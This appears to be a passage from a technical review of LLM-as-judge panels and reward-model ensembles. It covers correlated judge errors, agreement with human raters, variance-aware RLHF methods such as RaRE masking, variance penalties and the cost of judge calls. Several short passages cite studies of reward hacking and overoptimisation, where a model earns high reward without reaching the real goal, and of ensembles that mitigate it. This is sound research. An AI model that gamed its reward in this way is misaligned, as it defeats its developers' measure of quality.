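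### Nine judges, ten judges

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families label 1,000 items from each of three ChaosNLI tasks. In MNLI and SNLI, the models decide whether a statement follows from a text, and in αNLI they choose which of two hypotheses better explains a pair of observations. A judge's label counts as an error if it differs from the most common label among 100 people.

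On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the effective number is

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

With this correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 2.56 independent judges. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.35 on SNLI, 2.48 on αNLI, and 1.99 on pairs of chatbot answers from RewardBench.

All nine judges were right on 290 of the MNLI items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors were independent, all nine would be wrong on less than one item. The judges were unanimous on 319 items, so on 29 of the 51 they all gave the same wrong label and the ensemble variance was zero. Calling these answers "wrong" is a little strong, because 36 of the 51 items came from the third of the sample with the most human disagreement, and on average 35% of people agreed with the panel's answer. Across all the items, disagreement among the judges had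 a rank correlation of 0.30 with disagreement among people.

Contested items make even independent people look correlated, because everyone is more likely to miss the most common label on those items. Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each item and found them equivalent to only 5.79, 4.78 and 4.03 independent labels. Those numbers correspond to correlations of 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16 between people's errors, compared with 0.39, 0.35 and 0.33 for the judges. Differences between items therefore seem to explain some of the judges' correlation, especially on αNLI, but not most of it.

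Hossain and colleagues found less correlation in a panel of small open models. They used five models with two prompts each, making ten judges. On RewardBench, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.206, which made the panel equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. They also compared several panels on the same 400 pairs of answers.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
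|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 10 | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| Those six and five open-model judges | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The strongest judges made few errors, but they often made the same ones. The effective number describes how much averaging reduces error, whatever the initial error, so it doesn't measure quality. In the table, three judges with an effective number of 1.41 easily beat ten with 3.75, though ties counted as wrong, which hurt the ten-judge panel most.

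### Thirty-two judges against 100 people

Both studies treat one label as correct, so they can't show whether a panel's votes resemble the full range of human opinion. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, label 1,000 items from each of the three ChaosNLI tasks. They then compared the share of judges that chose each label with the share among 100 people. (Li, Yu and Li are not the team that trained the six-category reward model.)

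Their error-matched size is the number of randomly chosen people whose votes would be as far from the human shares as the panel's votes are. Suppose people split 60%, 30% and 10% over three labels. The expected squared distance between one random person's label and these shares is

1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54

and for m people it is 0.54/m. If the panel splits 90%, 10% and 0%, its squared distance is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14. The panel is then worth 0.54/0.14 = 3.9 people. Li and colleagues average both distances over all the items before dividing.

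Their diversity-matched size measures how differently the judges deviate from people, not how far. For each pair of judges, they compute the similarity c of the deviations from the human shares, which works like a correlation but doesn't subtract the averages. They then average c² over all pairs:

diversity = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average c²)

The diversity-matched size is the number of simulated people with the same diversity. On MNLI, the average c² is 0.212, which gives a diversity of 4.23 and a size of 4.24 people.

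| | MNLI | SNLI | αNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-matched size | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 |
| Diversity-matched size | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 |

The sizes differ mainly because one formula squares the similarities. If every pair of the 32 judges had a similarity of 0.4, the formula without squares would give 32 / (1 + 31 × 0.4) = 2.4, and the formula with squares would give 32 / (1 + 31 × 0.16) = 5.4. The error-matched size also depends on how far each judge is from people, but the diversity measure does not.

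More judges add little because the shared part of their deviations survives averaging. If the judges' deviations were uncorrelated, averaging 32 of them would leave 1/32, or 3%, of the variance. It left 44% on MNLI, 34% on SNLI and 36% on αNLI. We can use the paper's figures to estimate the error-matched size of random panels of other sizes:

| Judges | MNLI | SNLI | αNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
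| 5 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 32 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Unlimited | 2.4 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

The last row assumes that new judges would resemble the existing ones.

Li and colleagues repeated the test with a partly different panel of 32 judges on 1,000 online comments from Civil Comments, each rated for toxicity by at least 50 people. The error-matched size was 1.49 and the diversity-matched size was 2.84, so the gap between them also appears outside ChaosNLI. They sampled comments evenly across five levels of toxicity, so contested comments are probably more common here than in ordinary data.

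### How a more varied panel can do worse

Li and colleagues constructed an example in which the more diverse panel recovers human opinion less accurately. In it, people split 50–50 on every item, and each panel has four judges that choose each label half the time.

In panel A, judges 1 and 2 always agree, and so do judges 3 and 4, but the two pairs are unrelated. Two of the six pairings therefore have a similarity of 1, and the other four have a similarity of 0. In panel B, all six pairings have a similarity of 0.5.

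| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Average squared similarity | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Diversity | 2.00 | 2.29 |
| Squared distance from human shares | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Error-matched size | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Panel B is 14% more diverse but 25% further from human judgments. The diversity measure squares the similarities between judges, so exact duplicates lower it heavily. But the unsquared similarity matters for the panel's average, and it is higher in panel B.

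Squaring also removes the sign. If panel A's duplicates always gave opposite answers instead, the diversity would still be 2, but the votes would split 50–50 on every item.

A second problem in the real panels was that some of the more unusual judges were further from human opinion. Among MNLI panels of the same size, the rank correlation between diversity and closeness to human opinion was at least 0.96 at the sizes reported. On αNLI it was between 0.22 and 0.42, but it rose to at least 0.94 after the researchers adjusted for how far the individual judges were from human opinion.

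### Swapping two judges

The most accurate judges do not always make the best panel. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them. Among the replacements that raised the panel's accuracy, they chose those that made it most diverse.

In the five-judge panel for MNLI, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Haiku 4.5 (18th and 24th in accuracy) replaced Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.7-plus (second and fifth). The accuracy of the panel's majority vote rose from 73.3% to 74.1%. The panel's error-matched size rose from 2.13 to 2.55, which is higher than the 2.30 for all 32 judges together.

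Accuracy improved in all eight combinations of dataset and panel size, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The diversity-matched size grew by 25% to 56% and the error-matched size by 11% to 33%. The judges dropped from the panels were among the six most accurate, but they mostly made the same mistakes as the others.

These gains are probably overestimated, because the researchers considered 3,645 panels of five and 6,475 panels of seven and measured the winners on the same items they had used to select them. The method also needs many human labels per item to measure both accuracy and diversity. Still, the results suggest that a developer with some densely labelled items should use them to choose judges before adding more judges.

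### Agreeing on something else

Agreement among judges can mislead even when they agree no more than people do. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) studied 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five LLM judges scored each answer on three rubrics. The table gives the average correlation between the scores of two judges, two people, or one of each.

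| Rubric | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the first two rubrics, which Mukherjee and colleagues call subjective, judges agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, but judges agreed much less with people. The gap was smaller for task quality, which covers requirements that a rater can check.

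They also tested whether averaging more judges helps. They set aside one of the three raters, and compared both that rater and the judges with the average of the other two. They report the results as angles, which convert to these approximate correlations:

| Rubric | One judge | Five judges | Unlimited judges | The third person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
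| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Two judges were enough to beat one person on task quality, but on the subjective rubrics even an unlimited panel is projected to do worse than one person. That projection extends a trend over only five judges, and the shortfall for hallucinations is too small to rely on. The comparison also includes only one objective rubric, and classifying hallucinations as subjective is debatable, since a rater could check many of them against the facts.

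Training the judges on human ratings made their scores vary more but barely increased their correlation with people's. On a separate set of health questions, three open models' scores initially varied little from one answer to the next, with an average standard deviation 32% as large as people's. Fine-tuning raised this to 107%, but the angle between the models' scores and people's fell only from 87.7° to 87.1°, where 90° means no correlation.

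### Asking the same model again

Repeated calls to one model are the cheapest way to build a panel, but they help even less. In *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026), language models estimated what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. The researchers had at least 50 ratings from members of each group for each of 120 comments. If k estimates have bias b, variance V and correlation γ, the expected squared error of their average is

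b² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

Averaging repeated calls to the same model reduces random error but not bias. Suppose a model's estimates are 10 percentage points too low on average and vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the calls are independent apart from the bias. Averaging ten calls lowers the root-mean-square error only from 11.2 to 10.1 points, because most of the error is bias.

Amin and colleagues found the same pattern in practice. Averaging repeated estimates from one model was only modestly better than using a single estimate, because the estimates barely varied. Raising the temperature brought limited gains. Mixing models from different families helped somewhat more, though the mixtures were often still worse than the best single model.

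### Possible causes

Judges may agree with one another because developers train them on much of the same public text. None of these studies tests this directly. Doing so would require models trained on different data but otherwise alike. Comparing models from different developers is a weak substitute because their training data may overlap.

Comparisons of models from the same family with models from different families show only small or inconsistent differences. In Kohli's panel, errors had a correlation of about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different families. Hossain and colleagues found a higher correlation within families on one dataset and a lower one on another. When Li and colleagues allowed only one model per developer in panels of nine, the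 median diversity-matched size rose by at most 0.11. Using models from several companies is therefore not enough to make a panel's judges independent.

A second possible explanation is shared post-training, in which developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it to follow instructions and give answers that raters prefer. Hossain and colleagues trained three small models with GRPO and found that the correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. But they used only 100 training steps and about 200 pairs of answers, far less than a commercial developer would, so the result is weak evidence about frontier models. Amin and colleagues compared versions of Ministral 3 before and after post-training, and found that it cut the variance of the estimates about tenfold and generally increased their bias. This helps explain why one model gives similar answers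 each time it is asked, but not why different models make the same mistakes.

The third possibility is that every judge tries to give the answer that most people would accept. On the ChaosNLI tasks, each judge had to choose one label per item, so it could not also report a minority view. If every judge chose the majority label on an item that splits people 70–30, the panel would be unanimous. Its squared distance from the human shares would be 0.18, compared with an average of 0.42 for one random person, so the panel would be worth 2.3 people whether it had one judge or 32.

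Li and colleagues tested part of this idea with an artificial judge that always returns the most common human label. Real judges' deviations from the shares of people choosing each label were more concentrated in one direction than simulated people's deviations were. The artificial judge reproduced 77% of this extra concentration on MNLI and 99% on SNLI.

Reporting the majority view could explain why judges agree on contested items when they choose the popular answer. It can't explain the errors they share, because a judge that always gave the most common human label would make none. Li and colleagues' judges matched that label on an average of 66% of MNLI items, and all 32 missed it on 38 items.

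Written reasoning may also push judges towards one answer. When Kohli's judges reasoned before answering, the correlation between their errors rose from 0.391 to 0.456. Amin and colleagues found that reasoning often led a model to apply a fixed definition of toxicity instead of estimating how many people would object. Both results are consistent with judges looking for one correct answer, but neither study isolates that as the cause.

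### What averaging still achieves

A panel equivalent to two independent judges is still better than one judge of the same quality. At Kohli's correlation of 0.391, the mean of nine judges' errors has 46% of the variance of a single judge's error. Five judges also agreed with people better than one judge on all three of Mukherjee and colleagues' rubrics. The best single judge sometimes beats the panel, as it did by 6.5 percentage points on SNLI in Kohli's study, but a developer needs human labels to identify that judge.

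A single model can also be useful for estimating a group's average view. Amin and colleagues found that one model's estimate of the share of women who would call a comment toxic was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers. The model has an advantage because it estimates a percentage directly, while each person answers only yes or no. On a second dataset, its estimates were less accurate for smaller and more narrowly defined groups.

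Matching a few labels isn't a demanding standard, however. If 30% of a group would call a comment toxic, the share among four random members has a standard deviation of

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 4) = 0.23

so an estimate that is wrong by 23 percentage points does equally well. That may be acceptable for an average over many comments, but it is a poor guide to disagreement about one of them. An estimate of 7% instead of 30% would put the variance of people's answers at 0.07 instead of 0.21, and a contested comment would look almost settled.

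## Does using the variance produce a better-trained model?

In small experiments, training rules that use the variance have made models less likely to end up worse than they started. Gains in average quality are mostly small or uncertain, and none of these experiments used ratings from people who disagree.

Developers use the variance to stop a model from exploiting errors in its reward, which requires a variance that is large where the reward is likely to be wrong. They also use it to account for differences between people, which requires a different variance, that of people's ratings.

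Some methods combine ensemble disagreement with annotator disagreement. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, lowers the weight of a reward when either is high. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward without achieving the real goal. Singha tested the method on grid worlds and simulated robots, not language models, and simulated the annotators too. The method treats their ratings as noisy readings of one reward, so it cannot represent legitimate differences in taste.

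### Ensembles against overoptimisation

Coste and colleagues studied overoptimisation, in which a model's reward keeps rising after its true quality has begun to fall. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. They then trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on its preference labels. In some runs, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between raters.

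They first used the ensembles to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Taking the minimum score and penalising variance both prevented overoptimisation, while averaging prevented it only when the labels were clean. All three rules improved the final quality over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. Some of the benefit therefore comes from averaging several models, without using the variance.

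In reinforcement learning, using the ensemble's minimum score or penalising its variance reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty for drift from the starting model, with a weight of 0.01, eliminated the rest. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final quality.

These results concern only the exploitation of errors. The large reward model gives each answer one number, so each answer has a single true reward by design. The labels are also flipped at random, whereas people disagree more about some answers than others.

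Like a judge panel, an ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share. These five reward models started from the same language model and learned from the same data, so they may share errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) describe this limit in *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*.

### Moving less where the reward is uncertain

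The ten reward models in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* disagreed substantially. Their different zero points can't explain all of the disagreement, because the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one also varied widely between models. The models may still have ranked the two answers the same way, since leads of 2 and 6 favour the same answer.

The paper's training method leaves the reward alone and uses the variance to limit how far the model can move. Apart from a constant, the model maximises

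reward − variance × log(new probability of the answer / original probability)

Doubling an answer's probability lowers the reward by 0.69 points if the variance is 1 and by 2.77 points if it is 4. The model therefore changes most where the ensemble's scores vary least.

The researchers trained GPT-2, a small 2019 language model, 80 times with this method and 80 times with an ordinary drift penalty. They adjusted the penalties so that the two methods moved the model about equally far from its starting point. They used scores from a larger reward model as the "true" rewards.

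| | Ordinary penalty | Variance-aware penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean true reward | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Variance between training runs | 0.076 | 0.012 |
| Runs that ended below the starting model | 29% | 5% |

The difference between the means isn't statistically significant. The method made bad outcomes rarer but didn't improve the typical outcome. The lower risk of a bad outcome still matters to a developer who can do only one training run.

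Six more experiments used commercial language models as judges. The researchers prompted each judge to represent a diverse population and to give an interval for a text's aesthetic value, making it wider if people would disagree. They drew each training reward at random from the interval and used its midpoint as the true reward. The share of runs that ended below the starting model fell by 5 to 29 percentage points. But this set-up treats predicted disagreement between people as random noise around one correct score. The results show that the method works under that noise, but they don't show that the trained models serve a divided public better.

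### RaRE: two judges as a training signal

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu and colleagues present a method called RaRE (Rubrics as Rewards with Ensembles). The judges score each answer against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover. RaRE gives confident judges more weight and masks answers on which the judges differ too much.

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on medical prompts. They then tested it on the 3,931 English prompts in the HealthBench benchmark, with GPT-4o mini as the grader.

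| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average and mask | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, confidence weights | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, plain average and mask | 0.295 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, confidence weights and mask | 0.364 |

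Plain averaging produced a worse model than DeepSeek alone. The full method beat the best single judge by 0.025, and their 95% intervals don't overlap. GPT-4o mini was both a training judge and the grader, so the researchers had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another developer, regrade the same answers. The full method still led, scoring 0.355 against 0.332 for DeepSeek alone. The masked average of Gemini and DeepSeek fell to 0.322 and lost its lead over DeepSeek.

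Whether the mask caused the gain is less clear. It helped when the reward was the average of Gemini and DeepSeek, but training on the masked average of DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini did worse than training on either judge alone. In another run, GPT-4o mini supplied the whole reward and the second judge was used only to decide which answers to mask. That model scored 0.342, barely above the 0.339 without a mask.

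The scores also vary unevenly with the masking threshold. Liu and colleagues ran these comparisons on parts of HealthBench, so the two columns aren't directly comparable.

| Threshold | Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, confidence weights |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0.314 | 0.331 |
| 0.15 | 0.251 | – |
| 0.25 | 0.301 | 0.235 |
| 0.30 | 0.330 | 0.365 |
| 0.35 | 0.273 | 0.337 |

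Much of this variation probably comes from chance differences between training runs. In the first column, the judges gave whole-number ratings from 1 to 10, and the mask divides the gap between their ratings by 9 and compares the result with the threshold. A gap of two points gives 0.22 and a gap of three gives 0.33. Thresholds of 0.25 and 0.30 therefore mask the same gaps, yet the two runs scored 0.301 and 0.330. That difference is larger than the full method's lead over the best single judge, although some of it may come from the smaller test set of 1,000 prompts.

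When Liu and colleagues replaced their confidence weight, 1/(1 + variance), with the probability of the judge's most likely rating, the trained model's score fell from 0.336 to 0.214, below the untrained model's. For a judge that puts 90% on "4" and 10% on "5", the two weights are 0.92 and 0.90. Such a small difference is unlikely to cause such a large drop by itself.

The published intervals for HealthBench come from resampling the test prompts, so they don't cover variation between training runs. Liu and colleagues also checked their chosen threshold on prompts they hadn't used to select it, and the model scored 0.362. That shows the result isn't specific to one set of prompts, but another training run with the same settings could still score quite differently.

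For science, they did repeat the training with five random seeds. They tested the models on half of GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions. The full method averaged 41.2% and the best single judge 40.6%. The difference is less than one question out of 99 and isn't statistically significant. When they reordered the answer choices ten times for one trained model per method, RaRE scored 39.3% and the best single judge 38.4%, which is also too close to tell which is better.

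### What the mask removes

The mask mostly detects differences in strictness between the judges. In four later runs with GPT-4o mini and a newer DeepSeek model, it removed about a quarter of the answers. GPT-4o mini had given the higher score to 99.6% of the removed answers.

If one judge is consistently harsher than the other, the mask is more likely to remove answers when their disagreement is in that direction. At a threshold of 0.30 on a five-point scale, it removes answers whose two scores differ by more than 1.2 points. If GPT-4o mini usually scores one point higher, the mask removes an answer when that difference grows by more than 0.2 points, but a shift in the other direction has to exceed 2.2 points. Subtracting each judge's average score first would remove this imbalance.

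Masking can also discard a judge's correct objection. One prompt asked whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required a clear statement that they should not, but the answer argued that overriding the refusal could be justified. GPT-4o mini rated it 4.99 and DeepSeek 1.96. The mask set the answer's advantage to zero, so training didn't discourage a plain violation of the rubric. The same would happen to a dangerous answer if only one judge detected the danger.

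A mask also cannot remove faults that the judges share. Across 132 HealthBench prompts in the "emergent" category, all five single-judge models and both masked two-judge models scored lower than the untrained model. The best two-judge model lost 0.034 points there despite its high overall score. Some shared faults can be corrected more directly. Training with GPT-4o mini alone more than doubled the average answer length, and an explicit length penalty reversed most of the increase without lowering the score.

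### Choosing an answer and declining to choose

A developer can also use the variance after training, to select among answers. Wang and colleagues sampled rewards from their diffusion reward model and ranked answers by the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations. This lower confidence bound beat the plain mean in all nine comparisons, but only by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. By contrast, choosing from 32 answers instead of two raised accuracy by 6.4 points on one benchmark with the plain mean.

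Declining to choose between answers in close cases helped more. Wang and colleagues calculated how often a sampled reward for one answer exceeded a sampled reward for the other, and rejected the 30% of cases closest to an even split. On pairs of answers judged for helpfulness, this raised accuracy from 80.8% to 88.1%. These figures imply about 64% accuracy on the rejected pairs, so those pairs were indeed harder. The gains were similar or somewhat smaller in three other tests, which involved comparing pairs for harmlessness and choosing the best of several answers for helpfulness or harmlessness.

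The gain may not depend on the variance, because two answers with nearly equal means also produce an almost even split. An ordinary reward model could reject the pairs with the smallest reward gaps, and a fair test would compare the two rules. The developer still has to handle the rejected cases, such as by sending them to a person.

Wang and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter language model with several reward models and tested the results on two chat benchmarks.

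| Reward model used in training | Arena-Hard v2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.0 | 59.4 |
| ArmoRM | 1.0 | 71.5 |
| FsfairX | 1.3 | 73.6 |
| Diffusion reward model | 2.0 | 74.8 |

The diffusion model's lead is small. Its usual output for reinforcement learning is the mean of its samples, so the comparison is better evidence for using that mean than for using the variance.

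### When judge noise reverses the training signal

GRPO reinforces answers that score above their group's average, so noise does the most harm when it moves an answer across that average. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, calculate how often this happens. Let R be the variance of the true rewards in a group divided by the variance of the judge's errors, and let G be the number of answers. If the errors are normal and independent, an answer one standard deviation from the true average gets an advantage with the correct sign with probability

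Φ(√R / √(1 − 1/G))

With eight answers per group, the probability is 98% if R is 4, 86% if R is 1 and 70% if R is 0.25. The probability is lower for answers closer to the average.

Averaging several judges raises R in proportion to their effective number. If R is 0.25 with one judge, nine independent judges would raise the probability from 70% to 95%. Kohli measured an effective number of 2.18 for nine judges on one task, which would raise the probability to only 79%.

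Zheng and colleagues considered answers that must serve several people at once, such as a travel plan for a group. A judge has to decide how well the plan suits each traveller and how much weight to give each traveller. If two travellers' satisfaction scores are 9 and 3 out of 10, equal weights give the plan a score of 6, while weights of 60% and 40% give 6.6. If both are 6, the weights make no difference. Inconsistent weights therefore add the most noise to the scores of plans that suit some people and not others.

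To measure this noise, they had judges score reworded versions of the same plans. Changing the order in which a plan discussed three travellers could move one judge's score from 3.5 to 5.5. Changes in the weights explained only 2% to 7% of the score variance.

Their remedy is a reward that sets each traveller's weight before any plan is scored, gives more weight to travellers whose needs are harder to meet, and estimates each traveller's satisfaction separately. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model once with this reward and once with an ordinary judge, then tested both versions on 650 new tasks.

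| Reward | Group utility | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.17 | 48.1 |
| Ordinary judge | 6.50 | 46.4 |
| Fixed weights, separate estimates | 7.07 | 49.8 |

Training with the ordinary judge raised group utility but lowered fairness, while training with the new reward improved both. The new reward also checks facts and constraints with software, so the weights may not explain all of the improvement. Zheng and colleagues didn't train a model with equal weights, although equal weights had been about as stable in their scoring tests. The travellers' wishes came from written profiles, not from people rating the finished plans.

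### Should contested answers receive a lower reward?

Suppose a developer does know how people would rate each answer. The argument for penalizing variance is that fewer people would get an answer they dislike. For example, suppose 80% of users rate a very short answer 5 and the other 20% rate it 2, while everyone rates a medium-length answer 4. The short answer has the higher mean (4.4), but its variance is 1.44. Subtracting half the variance lowers its score to 3.68, below the medium-length answer's 4. Choosing the medium-length answer lowers the rating by one point for 80% of users and raises it by two points for the other 20%. This is reasonable if a bad answer does more harm than an excellent one does good.

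But a variance penalty also lowers the score of an answer that pleases some people more without displeasing anyone. Suppose everyone rates a plain explanation 3. Adding an example from one region's cooking raises the rating to 5 for the fifth of users who live there, and everyone else still gives it 3. The mean rises to 3.4 and the variance to 0.64. If the developer subtracts the full variance, the new answer scores 2.76 and loses to the plain one, which nobody prefers. Over many prompts, such a penalty would suppress minority tastes and make answers blander, because jokes and firm opinions rarely please everyone equally.

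Comparing answers by the ratings of the worst-served users avoids this problem. The lowest fifth of ratings averages 2 for the very short answer and 4 for the medium one, so the medium answer wins. The two explanations tie at 3, so the mean can break the tie in favour of the regional example. This rule requires a good estimate of how people's ratings are distributed, though, and a panel's scores are a poor substitute.

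Sometimes no answer satisfies everyone. If half the public wants a chatbot to comply with a request and half wants it to refuse, both answers can have the same variance. A variance penalty would then lower both scores equally, and may favour a vague reply that satisfies neither half.

### Alternatives to one compromise

A clarifying question can help when people disagree because they read the prompt differently. Zhang and colleagues found this cause in about a fifth of the contested pairs they examined. But the user has to reply before getting an answer, and training may discourage such questions, since the judge in their study scored requests for clarification lower than answers that covered several readings.

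Offering several answers works when people prefer different styles. For example, a chatbot can give a two-line summary followed by the details, though this makes the response longer. The approach doesn't work for disputes over safety, because including the disputed content means siding with those who want it.

Personalisation lets each user have a different answer, but a developer can't tell from the variance alone which user wants which answer. The developer also needs the user's stated wishes or enough of their past ratings to separate stable tastes from noise. Zhou and colleagues' PRISM can use a description of what the user wants, but their test on synthetic comparisons measured how well it predicts preferences, not whether real users are happier with a model trained this way.

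None of the training experiments compared any of these alternatives with a variance penalty. Zheng and colleagues came closest by training a model to serve several people, but each group received a single plan. A direct comparison would test a compromise answer, a clarifying question, several answers and a personalised answer on the same users, and count how many users each option serves badly.

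## What do several judge calls per completion cost, and when are they worth it?

Judge calls are cheap compared with human ratings, and the first few extra calls make a mean score noticeably steadier. But a few calls are a poor way to measure disagreement about a single completion, because a variance calculated from three or five scores is very imprecise.

### The price of one pass

The cost of scoring a set of completions is

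cost = prompts × completions per prompt × judges × price per call

price per call = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Suppose a developer scores eight completions for each of 10,000 prompts. Each call has 3,000 input tokens, of which 2,500 are for the instructions, rubric and examples, and 500 are for the prompt and completion. The judge writes a short explanation and a score, which together take 200 tokens. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so a call costs $0.006 + $0.002 = $0.008. The table also includes two cheaper models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with Luna's rates taken from OpenAI's *Pricing*.

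| Judge model | Price per call | One judge | Three judges | Five judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | $0.008 | $640 | $1,920 | $3,200 |
| Sonnet 5.5, with caching | $0.00325 | $260 | $780 | $1,300 |
| Sonnet 5.5, with caching and batch discount | $0.00163 | $130 | $390 | $650 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.00084 | $67 | $202 | $336 |
| Haiku 5.5 | $0.0004 | $32 | $96 | $160 |

A panel with one judge from each model would cost $739 without discounts, and Sonnet accounts for 87% of that. Long reasoning costs more than extra judges. Five Sonnet judges would cost $10,400 if each wrote 2,000 tokens instead of 200. In reinforcement learning, the developer pays for judging again on every pass through the prompts, because the model writes new completions each time.

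### Caching, delay and limits

Caching saves money when many calls begin with the same text. The provider stores its computation for that text and, for Sonnet 5.5, charges $0.10 per million tokens to reuse it instead of $2. The instructions and rubric therefore have to come before the prompt and completion. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, storing the text costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and the stored copy expires after five minutes unless another call uses it.

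The cached copy of the prompt becomes available only when the first response begins, so calls sent at the same moment are all billed at the full price. A developer can avoid this by sending one call to each judge model and waiting for the response to start before sending the rest. Short prompts may not qualify for caching. For several older models, Anthropic set a minimum of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens.

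The batch discount halves the price, but the results arrive later. It suits scoring a fixed dataset, not a training run that needs scores before each update.

Judges can work in parallel, so a panel takes as long as its slowest call. If one GRPO update uses 512 completions and one call in 1,000 stalls for a minute, the chance of at least one stall is 40% with one judge per completion and 92% with five.

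Anthropic limits requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, separately for each class of model, according to its *Rate limits* page. At 1,000 requests per minute, one judge's 80,000 calls take 80 minutes, and five judges' 400,000 calls take almost seven hours if they share a limit. Five judges from different classes or companies could still finish in 80 minutes, because each would have its own limit. Bursts of calls can fail even below the limit, because Anthropic may enforce 60 requests per minute as one per second. Anthropic also caps monthly spending at $500 and $1,000 on its two lower tiers, which is less than the $3,200 that five Sonnet judges would cost.

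### A steadier mean, but an unreliable variance

The standard error of a mean falls with the square root of the number of independent scores, so four scores halve it. A variance is harder to estimate. If k scores are independent and normally distributed with true variance σ², the sum of their squared deviations divided by σ² follows a chi-squared distribution. That distribution has mean k − 1 and variance 2(k − 1), so

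relative error of the variance = √(2(k − 1)) / (k − 1) = √(2/(k − 1))

The last column of the table gives the chance that the panel ranks two completions in the wrong order when one has twice the true variance of the other.

| Judges | Error of the mean, if σ = 1 | Relative error of the variance | 95% range of the measured variance, if σ² = 1 | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 100% | 0.03 to 3.69 | 33% |
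| 5 | 0.45 | 71% | 0.12 to 2.79 | 26% |
| 9 | 0.33 | 50% | 0.27 to 2.19 | 17% |
| 33 | 0.17 | 25% | 0.57 to 1.55 | 3% |

Three calls may therefore give a usable mean but little information about disagreement on that completion. If the judges share errors, the relative error of the variance estimate stays the same.

Real scores aren't normally distributed, and rare objections are especially hard to measure. If one in ten possible judges would object to a completion and the rest agree, a panel of five contains no objector 59% of the time, and the relative error of the panel's variance is 123%. If the possible judges split evenly between two scores, the error is 32%.

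These errors average out over many completions. Across 400 completions with the same true variance, five judges per completion estimate the average variance to within about 4%, so a small panel can still show differences in average variance between large groups of completions.

### The best number of calls on a fixed budget

A developer who wants to know a model's average score can buy more completions or more judge calls per completion. Let b be the variance between completions, w the independent noise of one call, g the cost of generating a completion and c the cost of a call. With n completions and k calls for each,

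variance of the average = (b + w/k) / n

total cost = n(g + kc)

For a fixed budget B, n is B/(g + kc). Substituting this gives

variance of the average = (b + w/k)(g + kc) / B = (bg + wc + bck + wg/k) / B

Only the last two terms depend on k. Their sum is smallest when bc = wg/k², so

k = √((g/c) × (w/b))

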